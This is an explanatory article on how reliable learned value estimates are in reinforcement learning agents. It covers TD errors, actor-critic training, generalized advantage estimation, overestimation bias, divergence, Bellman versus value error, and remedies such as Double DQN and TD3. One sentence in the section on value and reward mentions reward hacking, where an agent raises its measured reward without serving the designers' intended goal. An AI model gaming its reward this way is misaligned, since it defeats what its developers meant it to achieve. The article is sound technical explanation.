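# How reliable are learned value estimates in reinforcement learning agents?

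## What is a value estimator, and what would make one reliable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go, chess and video games, to control simulated robots and to train language models. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. For example, a chess program may receive no reward until the game ends. Many agents therefore include a trained component, called a value estimator, that predicts from the current situation how much reward is still to come. Its predictions affect what the agent learns and, in many designs, what it does, so a wrong prediction can lead to wrong behaviour. Judging an estimator requires knowing exactly what it predicts and how the agent uses the prediction.

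### States, rewards and values

An agent acts in discrete steps. At each step it is in some state s: a chess position, the joint angles of a robot, the text of a half-written answer. It takes an action a, and the environment (or a grader, for a language model) issues a reward r, which is a single number. The policy, written π, is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted:

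G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35% as much.

A value is an expected return. V(s) is the average return of an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the average return of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average action in state s.

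A corridor of three cells, A, B and C, illustrates all of these. The agent walks from A to B to C and out at the far end, and the only reward is 1, on leaving C. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1 at C, 0.9 at B and 0.81 at A. If A also has a side door through which the agent can leave at once for a reward of 0.6, then Q(A, door) = 0.6, while Q(A, walk) is still 0.81. Under a policy that chooses between the two with equal probability, V(A) is their average, 0.705, and walking on has an advantage of +0.105. Under a policy that always walks on, V(A) is 0.81 again, because a state's value depends on the policy.

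Values at neighbouring states constrain each other. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses the constraint:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over whatever is random in the step. In the corridor with the side door shut, the equation at A reads 0.81 = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9. A learned estimate will usually violate the equation, and the size of the violation on a single step is the prediction error, also known as the temporal-difference or TD error:

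δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the estimates are 0.5 at A and 0.9 at B. When the agent steps from A to B, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31. The learning rule adds a small fraction of that error to the estimate at A. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.531. Each later pass closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.81, so the estimate is about 0.70 after ten passes in total.

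The estimate at A improved here because the estimate at B was right. Training a value estimate on a target that contains another value estimate is called bootstrapping, and it spreads errors as readily as accurate estimates. If the estimate at B had been 0.4, the target at A would have been 0.36, and the same rule would have moved the estimate at A down from 0.5, further from the true value. The alternative is to wait until the agent has left the corridor and use the return it actually got. That target contains no estimates, but the agent can't learn from it until the episode ends, and in a task with much randomness a single return is often far from the average.

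### The actor and the critic

When a value estimator trains alongside a policy and helps to train it, the estimator is usually called the critic and the policy the actor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this design to a two-part system that Barto and colleagues used to solve a pole-balancing task in 1983. In its simplest form, one iteration of the training loop runs as follows.

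1. The actor picks an action a in state s, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
2. The critic's estimates at s and s′, together with r, give the prediction error δ.
3. The critic's weights change so that V(s) moves towards r + γV(s′).
4. The actor's parameters θ change by α δ ∇log π(a|s), where α is a learning rate. A positive δ makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

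The loop works because δ is a noisy sample of the advantage. It uses r + γV(s′) as an estimate of Q(s, a) and subtracts the critic's estimate of V(s). This holds only if the critic is right about s′, and the critic has to estimate the value of a policy that keeps changing. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) studies this mutual dependence in PPO, a widely used actor-critic method that limits the size of each policy update. Critic error biases the actor's update, and each change in the actor shifts the target that the critic is fitted to. The analysis bounds the effect in terms of the critic tracking error, which is the gap between the critic and the true value function of the current policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2000) gave the first proof that such a loop converges when the critic is a fitted function rather than a table. Their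 proof requires the critic to learn much faster than the actor.

How far should the actor's update depend on the critic at all? Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, turned that question into a single adjustable number. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the prediction errors from the present step onwards, with weights that shrink at each step:

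Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, only the first prediction error remains, so the estimate relies on one real reward and the critic's value estimate for the next state. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(s).

The corridor shows the difference. Suppose the side door is open again and the critic estimates 0.5 at A, 0.4 at B and 1 at C, so its estimate for B is far too low. At λ = 0, walking on scores 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.14 and the door scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the actor learns to take the door, which is the worse choice. At λ = 1, walking on scores 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 and the door still scores 0.1, so the actor learns to walk on. The ranking changes at a λ of about 0.53. The error at A does not affect the ranking in either case, because the same 0.5 is subtracted from both scores.

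λ = 1 suits the corridor, where nothing is random, but it is often a poor choice in a long task. The return after any one action also reflects hundreds of other actions and random events, and the actor needs a great many samples to average them out. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise, since a biased update can lead to a bad policy even with unlimited data, but they accept a little bias in exchange for much less noise. They also point out that discounting with γ below 1 biases the update (relative to the undiscounted total) however good the critic is, whereas a λ below 1 introduces bias only where the critic is wrong. In their experiments on simulated walking robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ, which they attribute to a reasonably accurate critic.

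### Three uses of an estimate

Agents use value estimates in three ways, and the cost of an error differs a good deal among them.

The least demanding use of a value estimate is as a baseline, a number subtracted from the return to make the actor's update less noisy. If every action in some state leads to a return near 100, what matters is whether an action led to 101 or 99, and subtracting an estimate of 100 isolates that difference. A wrong baseline does not change the direction of the average update. The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so any changes in them sum to zero, and a quantity that is the same for every action drops out of the average. A critic that serves only as a baseline can therefore be badly wrong, but its errors will only slow learning.

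When value estimates are used as bootstrapped targets, the estimate at the next state is part of the training signal for the critic and, whenever λ is below 1, for the actor too. Errors in that estimate change the direction of learning, as the low estimate at B did. But the signal also includes the real reward at every step, which can correct the estimates over time if the agent keeps visiting the affected states.

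The most demanding use of a value estimate is as the quantity the agent maximises. An agent trained by Q-learning, for instance, takes the action with the highest estimated Q. In other designs, training adjusts the actor's parameters in the direction that raises the critic's output, and a game-playing program may search through many positions for the one with the highest estimate. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high, which is one source of overestimation.

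### Four tests of reliability

A critic can pass one reasonable test of accuracy and fail another, so a claim that a critic is "accurate" needs to specify the test used.

The simplest test of a value estimator is whether its predicted return is close to the average return that actually follows. Anyone who uses a critic's output as a forecast, for example of a robot's chance of finishing its task, needs this kind of accuracy.

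An agent that just has to choose among actions needs only a correct ranking of them. Estimates of 10.81 for walking on and 10.6 for the door are far from the true values but still lead to the right choice, whereas estimates of 0.70 and 0.72 are each within about 0.12 of the truth but lead to the wrong one. Ranking is hardest when the true values are close together. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents for Atari video games commonly repeat each chosen action for several frames. They note that one benefit is a wider gap between the values of different actions, which makes noisy estimates less likely to put them in the wrong order.

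Neither test specifies which states the examiner should pick. A critic is fitted to the states in its training data. Off distribution, in states unlike those, it extrapolates without any observed returns to support its estimates. If the training data contain no case of an agent using the side door, the estimate for the door could be almost anything, and an excellent score on the rest of the corridor would not show whether that estimate is wrong.

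Accuracy under optimisation pressure is an even stricter requirement. When an agent reaches an unfamiliar state by accident, the estimate may be wrong in either direction, and the error may not matter much. When an agent, a search procedure or an opponent looks for states with particular estimates, the errors it finds are a biased sample. A critic that is badly wrong about one state in a million will do well in any ordinary test but fail if something searches for that state.

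### The Monte Carlo reference

All four tests compare an estimate with a true value, and outside toy problems nobody can calculate the true value. What researchers can do is measure it. They put the agent in state s, let it follow its policy to the end, record the return, and repeat. The average over N runs is the Monte Carlo estimate:

V(s) ≈ (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) applies the formula to a language model that solves mathematics problems step by step. The state is the question plus the steps so far, the return is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the value is the success rate from that point. A single run cannot test such a prediction, because if the true success rate is 50%, every return is still 0 or 1, and even a perfect critic's estimate differs from it by 0.5.

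The average is unbiased, but its typical error shrinks only with the square root of N, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Eight runs from a state with a true success rate of 50% leave a standard error of about 18 percentage points. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used far more runs to compare two ways of training a critic for simulated robots. After training an agent for 100,000 environment steps, the researchers drew 256 state-action pairs from its stored experience and ran 2,048 real rollouts from each. The total was more than 524,000 rollouts, over five for every step of training. Because the pairs came from the agent's own past experience, the comparison provides little evidence about accuracy off distribution. The error measure was also based on the median, so it doesn't reflect how large the few worst errors are. Testing a critic under optimisation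 pressure would require starting the rollouts from states the optimiser had selected.

A Monte Carlo reference also requires returning to the same state many times. This is easy for a language model, where the state is a piece of text, and for most simulators, but hard for a physical robot. The reference holds for only one policy, so one measured early in training is out of date once the actor has changed.

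A critic's own prediction errors are an unreliable measure of its accuracy, although training already produces them. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) compared the value error, which is the distance from the true value, with the Bellman error, which is the prediction error averaged over the chance outcomes of a step. The Bellman error measures only whether neighbouring estimates agree, so if all of them are too high together, most of the error cancels. At γ = 0.99, a critic that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of 1. More generally, they proved that an average Bellman error of 1 at that discount is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

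Gaps in the data make prediction error an even worse guide to accuracy. Suppose the corridor's records include the steps from A to B and from B to C but not the final step out of C. Estimates of 8.1, 9 and 10 for A, B and C then produce zero prediction error on every recorded step, even though all three are ten times too high. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that whenever a dataset lacks a step that matters for the policy, infinitely many wrong value functions fit it perfectly. In ordinary benchmark tasks, they also gave several training methods the same million steps of the policy's own experience. The method that minimised the Bellman error directly reached the lowest Bellman error but had a larger value error than a standard iterative method. A shrinking prediction error during training is therefore weak evidence that a critic is accurate.

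### Value, reward and reward models

The first practical pitfall that Bista (2026) lists in *Reinforcement Learning* is confusing reward with value. In work on language models, people also confuse these with the reward model. The reward function is the rule that issues the reward, such as a game's scoring system or a program that checks an answer against a key. A reward model is a network trained to replace that rule when nobody can write it down, typically by predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. A value estimator predicts the sum of future rewards from either source, given how the agent will behave.

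A reward model and a value estimator can both consist of a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number at each token (a word or piece of a word). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes them by how they are trained and used. Reward models learn from a fixed set of labelled or compared answers, while value functions learn from answers that the current policy writes and are used to calculate advantages. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) distinguishes them by time span, since a reward model scores the step just taken and a value model also accounts for what that step makes possible later.

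The distinction between value and correctness has measurable consequences. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, compares two models trained to detect faulty steps in mathematical solutions. One was trained on about 860,000 solutions labelled by the Monte Carlo method, which runs completions from each step and records whether they reach the right answer. The other was trained on some 264,000 samples in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. On a benchmark for finding the first faulty step, the model with human labels scored 56.5 and the Monte Carlo model 40.1. The Monte Carlo model did slightly better at picking the best of eight finished answers, with 65.9% against 64.9%, though a simple majority vote over the eight answers slightly outperformed both. Zhang and colleagues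 attribute the Monte Carlo model's weak result on faulty steps to its labels, which measure the chance of future success. A solver can recover from a wrong step or go astray after a correct one. The Monte Carlo labels were also noisy, so the distinction does not explain the whole gap, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model had learned to estimate value rather than correctness.

A value estimate can also be accurate when the reward itself is flawed. Hessel and colleagues describe the common practice, when training on Atari games, of clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that one set of learning parameters suits many games. If all the rewards in a game are larger than 1, the agent then maximises how often it scores and ignores how much. A critic trained on the clipped rewards could match its Monte Carlo reference in every state and still be useless for predicting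 the game score. Reward hacking, in which behaviour raises the measured reward without serving the intended goal, can likewise occur when the critic makes no errors, because the reference for a value estimate is the return the agent actually receives, whether or not it reflects what the designers intended.

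## Why do learned value estimates drift away from actual returns?

Standard training methods often prevent random errors in value estimates from cancelling out. Choosing the largest of several noisy estimates turns random errors into a consistent upward bias. Bootstrapping then passes the bias back to earlier states, and a network whose weights affect many states at once can amplify it. The policy also keeps changing, so the correct values change while the critic is still learning them.

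### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the actions available in the next state. Suppose that state offers ten actions whose true values are all 0, and that each estimate has an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution. The estimate for any one action is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. The target is therefore too high by about 1.54γ.

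Bootstrapping compounds the problem. Take a long chain of such states with no rewards and γ = 0.9, and suppose that every backup, which carries an estimate back one state, adds fresh errors of the same size. A bias of b at one state then becomes γ(b + 1.54) at the state before it. Starting from zero, the bias grows to 1.39, then 2.63, then 3.76, and reaches about 9.0 after ten backups. Its limit solves b = 0.9(b + 1.54), so it is 9 × 1.54, or about 13.9. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 152. Real agents usually accumulate less bias than this, because a small learning rate averages over many targets and errors for different actions tend to be correlated.

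Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first analysis of this bias. For n equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, they calculated an average overestimate of γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) per update. The bias is largest when many actions are about equally good, as in navigation, and vanishes when one action is so much better than the rest that the errors can't change which action ranks first. If the only reward is 1 at a distant goal, discounting alone makes states near the goal worth more than states further away, and even a small bias can reverse that order. On a 60-step path with five actions per state, their worst-case analysis predicts failure once ε exceeds about 0.009. In their simulated robot task, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One type of network often produced values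 that were too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

Randomness in the environment can produce the same bias even when the agent stores every value separately. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt used Q-learning to estimate the value of 170 roulette bets and of walking away. A $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average, so the best action is to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, the estimates for all the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67 under one learning-rate schedule and between $9.58 and $9.64 under another. An agent following either set of estimates would keep betting.

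The bias can also arise without randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proved that if the errors for m equally good actions sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is at least a third, whatever the source of the errors. The paper also compared the average estimates of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that DeepMind had trained to play Atari games from screen images, with the discounted returns the trained agent collected. It found overestimation in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns. A bias that is the same for every action doesn't change their ranking, so the harm comes from errors that differ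 between actions.

### The same bias in actor-critic methods

A robot that can set each joint to any torque has infinitely many possible actions, so its training method can't list them all and take the highest value estimate. One common design instead adjusts the actor, which chooses actions, in small steps that raise the value estimated by the critic. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that this also produces overestimation.

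One argument that critics overestimate value compares two small updates of equal size from the same policy. The first follows the critic's gradient, and the second follows the gradient of the true value, which no real agent has. The critic's estimate is at least as high for the first resulting policy as for the second, while the second policy's true value is at least as high as the first's. If the critic does not underestimate the second policy, then its estimate for the first, which the agent actually adopts, must be at least as high as that policy's true value. The bias from one step may be tiny, but it can compound because an overestimated action becomes more likely and its inflated value enters later targets.

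To test this in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a standard method of this kind, on two simulated walking robots. During training, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes that began in states from the agent's stored experience. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots. The proof does not apply directly to PPO, because PPO's actor learns from sampled advantages rather than the critic's gradient.

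### How estimates can diverge

Maximisation bias is bounded in the ten-action example, but with some combinations of methods, value estimates can grow without limit even though no step involves a maximum. This can happen when three conditions, known as the deadly triad, hold together: a network or other fitted function generalises across states, the targets are bootstrapped, and the data are off-policy, which means they do not match what the evaluated policy would experience.

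*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this drift with a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The estimator has a single weight w and estimates w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second, so an update at the first state has a prediction error of 0 + γ·2w − w, or (2γ − 1)w. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1 and training updates only the first state, w is about 2.2 after ten updates and about 2,200 after a hundred. The estimate keeps growing because each update raises it towards its target but raises the target by more.

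Suppose the second state nearly always leads back to itself. An update at that state has a prediction error of about −0.2w and multiplies w by about 0.96. If training samples the two states equally often, w still grows by nearly 4% per pair of updates. However, an agent that follows the policy spends many steps in the second state for each visit to the first. With ten updates at the second state for every one at the first, each set of eleven updates multiplies w by about 0.72, and the estimates shrink to the correct value.

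Removing either of the other two conditions also stops the growth. If the estimator stores a separate number for each state, updates at the first state don't change the second, and the first settles at 0.9 times the second's value, which may be wrong but is stable. If training uses actual returns, the target is always 0 and w shrinks towards it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, attributes such divergence to bootstrapping methods typically not minimising any fixed objective. Ordinary training reduces a defined error that has a lower bound, but here the updates change their own target.

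*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DQN meets all three conditions, since it trains a network on bootstrapped targets with stored experience from older policies. Yet DQN learned to play many games well. To test how often the triad causes problems in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any estimate above that limit soft divergence. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, and estimates frequently passed a million. No run diverged without limit, though, and the estimates typically came back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly if the estimator gets one more adjustable parameter. Its values first grow very large, then shrink and converge to zero.

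The same experiments varied each condition separately. Soft divergence became less common when the target included more real rewards before the bootstrapped estimate. It became more common when training concentrated on experiences with large prediction errors, which makes the data less like what the policy would encounter. It also became more common in larger networks. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a more flexible network would keep the value estimates of different states more separate, as a table does.

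Even stable learning can produce a worse policy when the function class is imperfect. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset with linear value functions. Their measure of misfit, the inherent Bellman error, is the largest gap between a one-step target and the closest function the estimator can represent. They proved that the policy's shortfall can grow with the square root of the misfit and that no algorithm can improve on that rate. Reducing the misfit 100-fold may therefore reduce the shortfall only tenfold.

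### A moving target

Even a perfect critic becomes wrong when the policy changes. In the corridor with its side door open, a critic can estimate the first cell's value exactly while the agent chooses at random. Once the agent has learned to always walk on, that same estimate is too low by 0.105.

Fujimoto and colleagues isolated this effect on a simulated hopping robot. They trained critics whose targets followed the latest estimates either immediately or with a delay. When the policy stayed fixed, immediate updating made the estimates more volatile, but all versions converged to similar values. When the actor learned from the critic at the same time, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge wildly. An inaccurate critic produced a poor policy, which made the critic even less accurate. They addressed this by updating the actor only half as often as the critic, so that the critic's error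 could shrink before the policy changed again. Removing the actor's delay from their full method reduced the score on two of four simulated robots and made little difference on the others.

The amount of training per unit of experience matters for a similar reason. When Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) doubled the number of updates per game step for their Atari agents in *Deep Double Q-learning*, the agents performed worse. They suggest that each update can change the policy substantially, so making fewer updates leaves more stored experience from each policy and the data change more slowly.

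Long training on changing targets can also leave a network less able to fit new targets than a freshly initialised one, a problem called loss of plasticity. One cause is hidden units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes such a unit's input below zero for every state, no error signal passes through the unit and its incoming weights stop changing. Weights can also grow so large that ordinary updates barely change them. The critic's estimates then lag further behind changes in the policy as training continues. Periodically resetting some of the network's layers restores its ability to learn, but makes its estimates worse until the new layers have caught up.

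### Why the training log can look healthy

A critic's training log usually records some form of prediction error, which can hide a bias shared by neighbouring states. The prediction error compares the value estimate at one state with the estimate at the next, so errors common to both largely cancel. Fujimoto et al. (2022) showed that the value error at a state equals the discounted sum of the Bellman errors that the policy will meet from that state onward. At γ = 0.99, Bellman errors of 0.1 on every step add up to a value error of 10 if they all have the same sign, but largely cancel if their signs vary.

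The logged Bellman error can be lower for the less accurate of two critics. For example, if γ = 0.99 and one critic's estimates are too high by 10 in every state, its Bellman error is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 everywhere. If a second critic's estimates are off by only 1, with a random sign in each state, its Bellman error is 0.01 when the errors at two successive states share a sign and 1.99 when they have opposite signs. The average is 1, which is ten times the first critic's Bellman error, even though the second critic's value errors are a tenth as large.

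Off-policy data produced a far larger mismatch. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics to evaluate an expert policy for simulated robots, using data from noisier versions of that policy. On the Humanoid robot with the noisiest data, directly minimising the Bellman error reduced the mean squared Bellman error to 0.07, but the value estimates were off by 63% of the average true value. An iterative method had a mean squared Bellman error of 484 but a value error of only 10%. Direct minimisation can adjust the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation, so it can reduce the error by changing the next state's estimate to match a wrong estimate for the current state. The iterative method holds the target fixed while it fits the current estimate, so it cannot do this.

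The iterative method's training loss was no better as a guide to value error. In a random environment, even a perfect critic can have a large logged squared error, because individual outcomes differ from their average.

In these experiments, Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among critics that were trained by the same algorithm and evaluated on the policy's own experience. Under those conditions, a falling Bellman error in the training logs is reasonable evidence of progress. But it doesn't measure how much value error remains, and it is a poor basis for choosing between critics trained in different ways.

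### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Double estimators are designed to remove the maximisation bias. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, trained on separate experience, and uses one to pick the action that looks best and the other to score it. In the ten-action example, the second set's errors are unrelated to the choice, so the average score is 0, the correct value. When the true values differ, however, a double estimator can underestimate the maximum. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with standard normal errors. A single set of estimates gives an average maximum of about 1.20. A double estimator picks the wrong action about 24% of the time and scores its choice without bias, so its average is about 0.76. This is slightly further from the true maximum of 1 than the single estimator's average.

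Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Double Q-learning for DQN, doesn't train a second network. It picks actions with the current network and scores them with an older copy that DQN already keeps. This raised the median score over 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's. But an older copy of the same network shares many of its errors, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of estimates on different batches of experience, sharing most of the network between them. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised the score in 47, but made training 11% slower.

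Making the two estimators more independent lowered the estimates further but did not improve performance. Two separate networks often produced underestimates. They still outperformed Double DQN by 23% on an aggregate score, compared with 31% for the shared design, but trained 25% slower than Double DQN. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and substantially harmed performance, evidently because halving each estimator's data did more harm than the remaining bias.

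Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Double DQN approach offered little improvement in actor-critic methods, because the policy changes so slowly that the current network and its older copy are nearly identical. Their method, TD3, trains two critics and builds the target from the lower of their two estimates. Removing this step cut the average return on the simulated Ant robot from 4,185 to 850. The return fell by more than 40% on Hopper and Walker2d but rose slightly on HalfCheetah.

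Taking the minimum of two estimates can introduce the opposite bias. If there is only one action to evaluate, there is no maximisation bias to correct, and the lower of two estimates with independent standard normal errors is too low by 0.56 on average. Repeated at every backup with γ = 0.9, this error accumulates to a bias of about −5. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation a much smaller problem than overestimation, since the actor avoids actions with low estimates and their errors do not spread through the policy. However, the agent may therefore never try a good action it has underrated. Designers often choose pessimistic estimates deliberately for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't test their estimates.

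Target networks address the feedback between estimates and targets. A target network is a copy of the critic that supplies the bootstrapped values and is frozen or changes slowly while the critic trains. In the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, the two variants that took their values from a target network were the most stable. A variant that corrected for maximisation bias but took its values from the current network soft-diverged in 33% of runs. Freezing the target delays divergence but doesn't remove its cause. In the two-state example, a frozen copy with w = 1 gives a target of 1.8, and the estimate at the first state climbs to 1.8 and stops. The next copy then raises the target to 3.24. Target networks also slow ordinary training, because the critic learns from out-of-date estimates and new information takes longer to reach earlier states.

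Ensembles reduce the noise that biases the maximum upward. Averaging four critics with independent errors halves the typical error, so the bias in the ten-action example falls from 1.54 to 0.77. Critics trained on the same experience share many errors, which limits the gain, and each extra network adds computation and memory. Averaged-DQN avoids training several networks by averaging several past copies of one. Nagarajan and colleagues note that the Atari tests of another method, Ensemble Bootstrapped Q-Learning, covered only 11 games and did not measure overestimation, so better scores there can't be attributed to more accurate values.

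Classification losses make the critic less sensitive to noisy and shifting targets. A critic usually learns by regression, which trains its single output to minimise the squared distance to a target. A target 100 away from the output therefore pushes it 100 times as hard as a target 1 away. A classification critic instead divides the range of possible returns into bins, outputs a probability for each, and estimates the value as the probability-weighted average of the bin values. Training compares these probabilities with a target distribution centred on the bootstrapped value, and the push on each output is limited however far away the target is. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother et al., 2024) argues for classification as a way to scale value-based methods to larger networks. Classification doesn't reduce maximisation bias, because a critic trained on inflated targets still learns inflated values.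 The designer must also fix the range of returns in advance, which stops estimates from growing without limit, but too narrow a range cuts off real returns and too wide a range makes the bins coarse.

Most of the evidence for double estimators comes from small networks. DQN and Double DQN have about 1.5 million parameters, and the 2025 comparison used the same basic design. That comparison found that Double DQN was still biased a decade after its introduction, and that sharing hidden layers between two estimators increased overestimation. Both findings are reasons for caution about larger models. A large model that trains several value outputs on top of one shared network would share layers in the same way.

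## How accurate are critics in games and simulated robots, and why can agents learn from poor ones?

A critic's predictions can be far from the actual returns and still help an agent learn. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found this with PPO and with TRPO, an older method that also limits how far one update can move the policy. The agents controlled three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and a Humanoid. The agents kept improving, although the Walker2d critics' predictions were off by about 50%.

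### Accurate on the targets, wrong about the returns

Each critic was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. In every iteration, the agent collected 2,048 steps of experience, and the critic was trained on them for ten passes. The target for each state was the previous critic's estimate plus the GAE advantage, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the critics on state-action pairs held out of training. The mean relative error was small and stable against the kind of targets used in training, but about 50% against returns, though some of that may be chance variation in individual returns. On the pairs used for training, the error against returns was small, which suggests that the critics had fitted the returns in their own batch without learning a function that was accurate on other pairs.

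With bootstrapping, a critic can easily come close to its targets while remaining far from the actual returns. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and never falls, so the true value of every state is 100. If the critic estimates 50 everywhere, its target at these settings is 58.4, of which 16.8 comes from real rewards and 41.6 from the critic's own estimates. The critic is then 14% below its target but 50% below the true value.

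The critic's main purpose in these methods is to make the actor's updates less noisy, so Ilyas and colleagues also tested how well it does this. They held a policy fixed, computed its update repeatedly from separate batches, and measured how closely the updates agreed in direction. They compared the agent's critic with no baseline and with a "true" value function, fitted to the returns of 5 million state-action pairs from the same policy. The "true" function made the updates far more consistent than the critic did. With the roughly 2,000 pairs that agents actually use per update, the critic made them only slightly more consistent than having no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost an order of magnitude less reward than agents trained with the critic.

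### Why a wrong baseline costs noise and not direction

The explanation starts with the actor's average update in a state s, which is

E[(G − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s)]

where G is the return that follows action a, and b(s) is the baseline. The baseline's contribution to this average is

E[b(s) ∇log π(a|s)] = b(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all actions. Since b(s) is the same for every action, it moves outside the sum. The gradient of log π is ∇π/π, so multiplying it by π leaves ∇π. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. No step requires b(s) to be accurate. Schulman and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the baseline can also depend on earlier states and actions.

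The noise does depend on the critic's accuracy. For example, a state might have two equally likely actions, whose returns are always 101 and 99, and the actor might have one parameter that controls the odds between them. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second.

| Baseline | Update after first action | Update after second action | Average update | Standard deviation |
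|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5 | −49.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 50 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three baselines give the same average. The agent needs 10,000 samples with no baseline, and 2,500 with a baseline of 50, to shrink the standard error to the size of that average. An estimate that is wrong by half therefore saves three quarters of the data, while a correct one would save almost all of it. Real tasks contain other randomness that no baseline can remove, so baselines save less there, but the pattern matches what Ilyas and colleagues found.

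The proof covers only the average update at a fixed policy. An actual agent takes one sampled update after another, and each changes the policy that produces the next sample. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect on an agent that trains on several versions of a task with one critic. In one example, the critic cannot tell two versions apart. The right action earns 1 in the easy version and 0.2 in the hard one, while the wrong action earns 0.9 and 0, respectively. Once the agent usually chooses correctly, the critic's estimate is close to 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2. Relative to that estimate, the wrong action in the easy version scores +0.3 and the right action in the hard version scores −0.4. Individual updates therefore reinforce the mistake and discourage the right choice, even though the average update is still in the right direction.

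For a simplified one-step task, Liu and colleagues proved that the agent eventually reaches the best policy with either a shared baseline or a separate one for each version. With the shared baseline, the agent can take a much longer route. To address this, they gave the critic, but not the actor, an input identifying the current version. Across 16 Procgen video games with procedurally generated levels, the better of two designs raised the aggregate return on unseen levels by 40.8%. In a pole-balancing control test whose two versions had identical physics, the extra input made no systematic difference, as expected from the theory. These experiments used PPO with GAE, so some of the gain may have come from reduced bias in the advantage estimates.

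### Where the protection ends

The proof needs the baseline to be the same for every action. When λ is below 1, the advantage also contains the critic's estimates for later states, and which states come later depends on the action. Let e(s) be the critic's estimate minus the true value. Substituting it into the GAE formula gives the error in the advantage:

−e(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[e(s₁) + γλ e(s₂) + (γλ)² e(s₃) + …]

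The first term, the baseline's error, drops out of the average update. The other terms are zero when λ = 1. At the settings Ilyas and colleagues used, the weights on the later errors add up to 0.83, so the proof does not rule out bias in their agents' updates.

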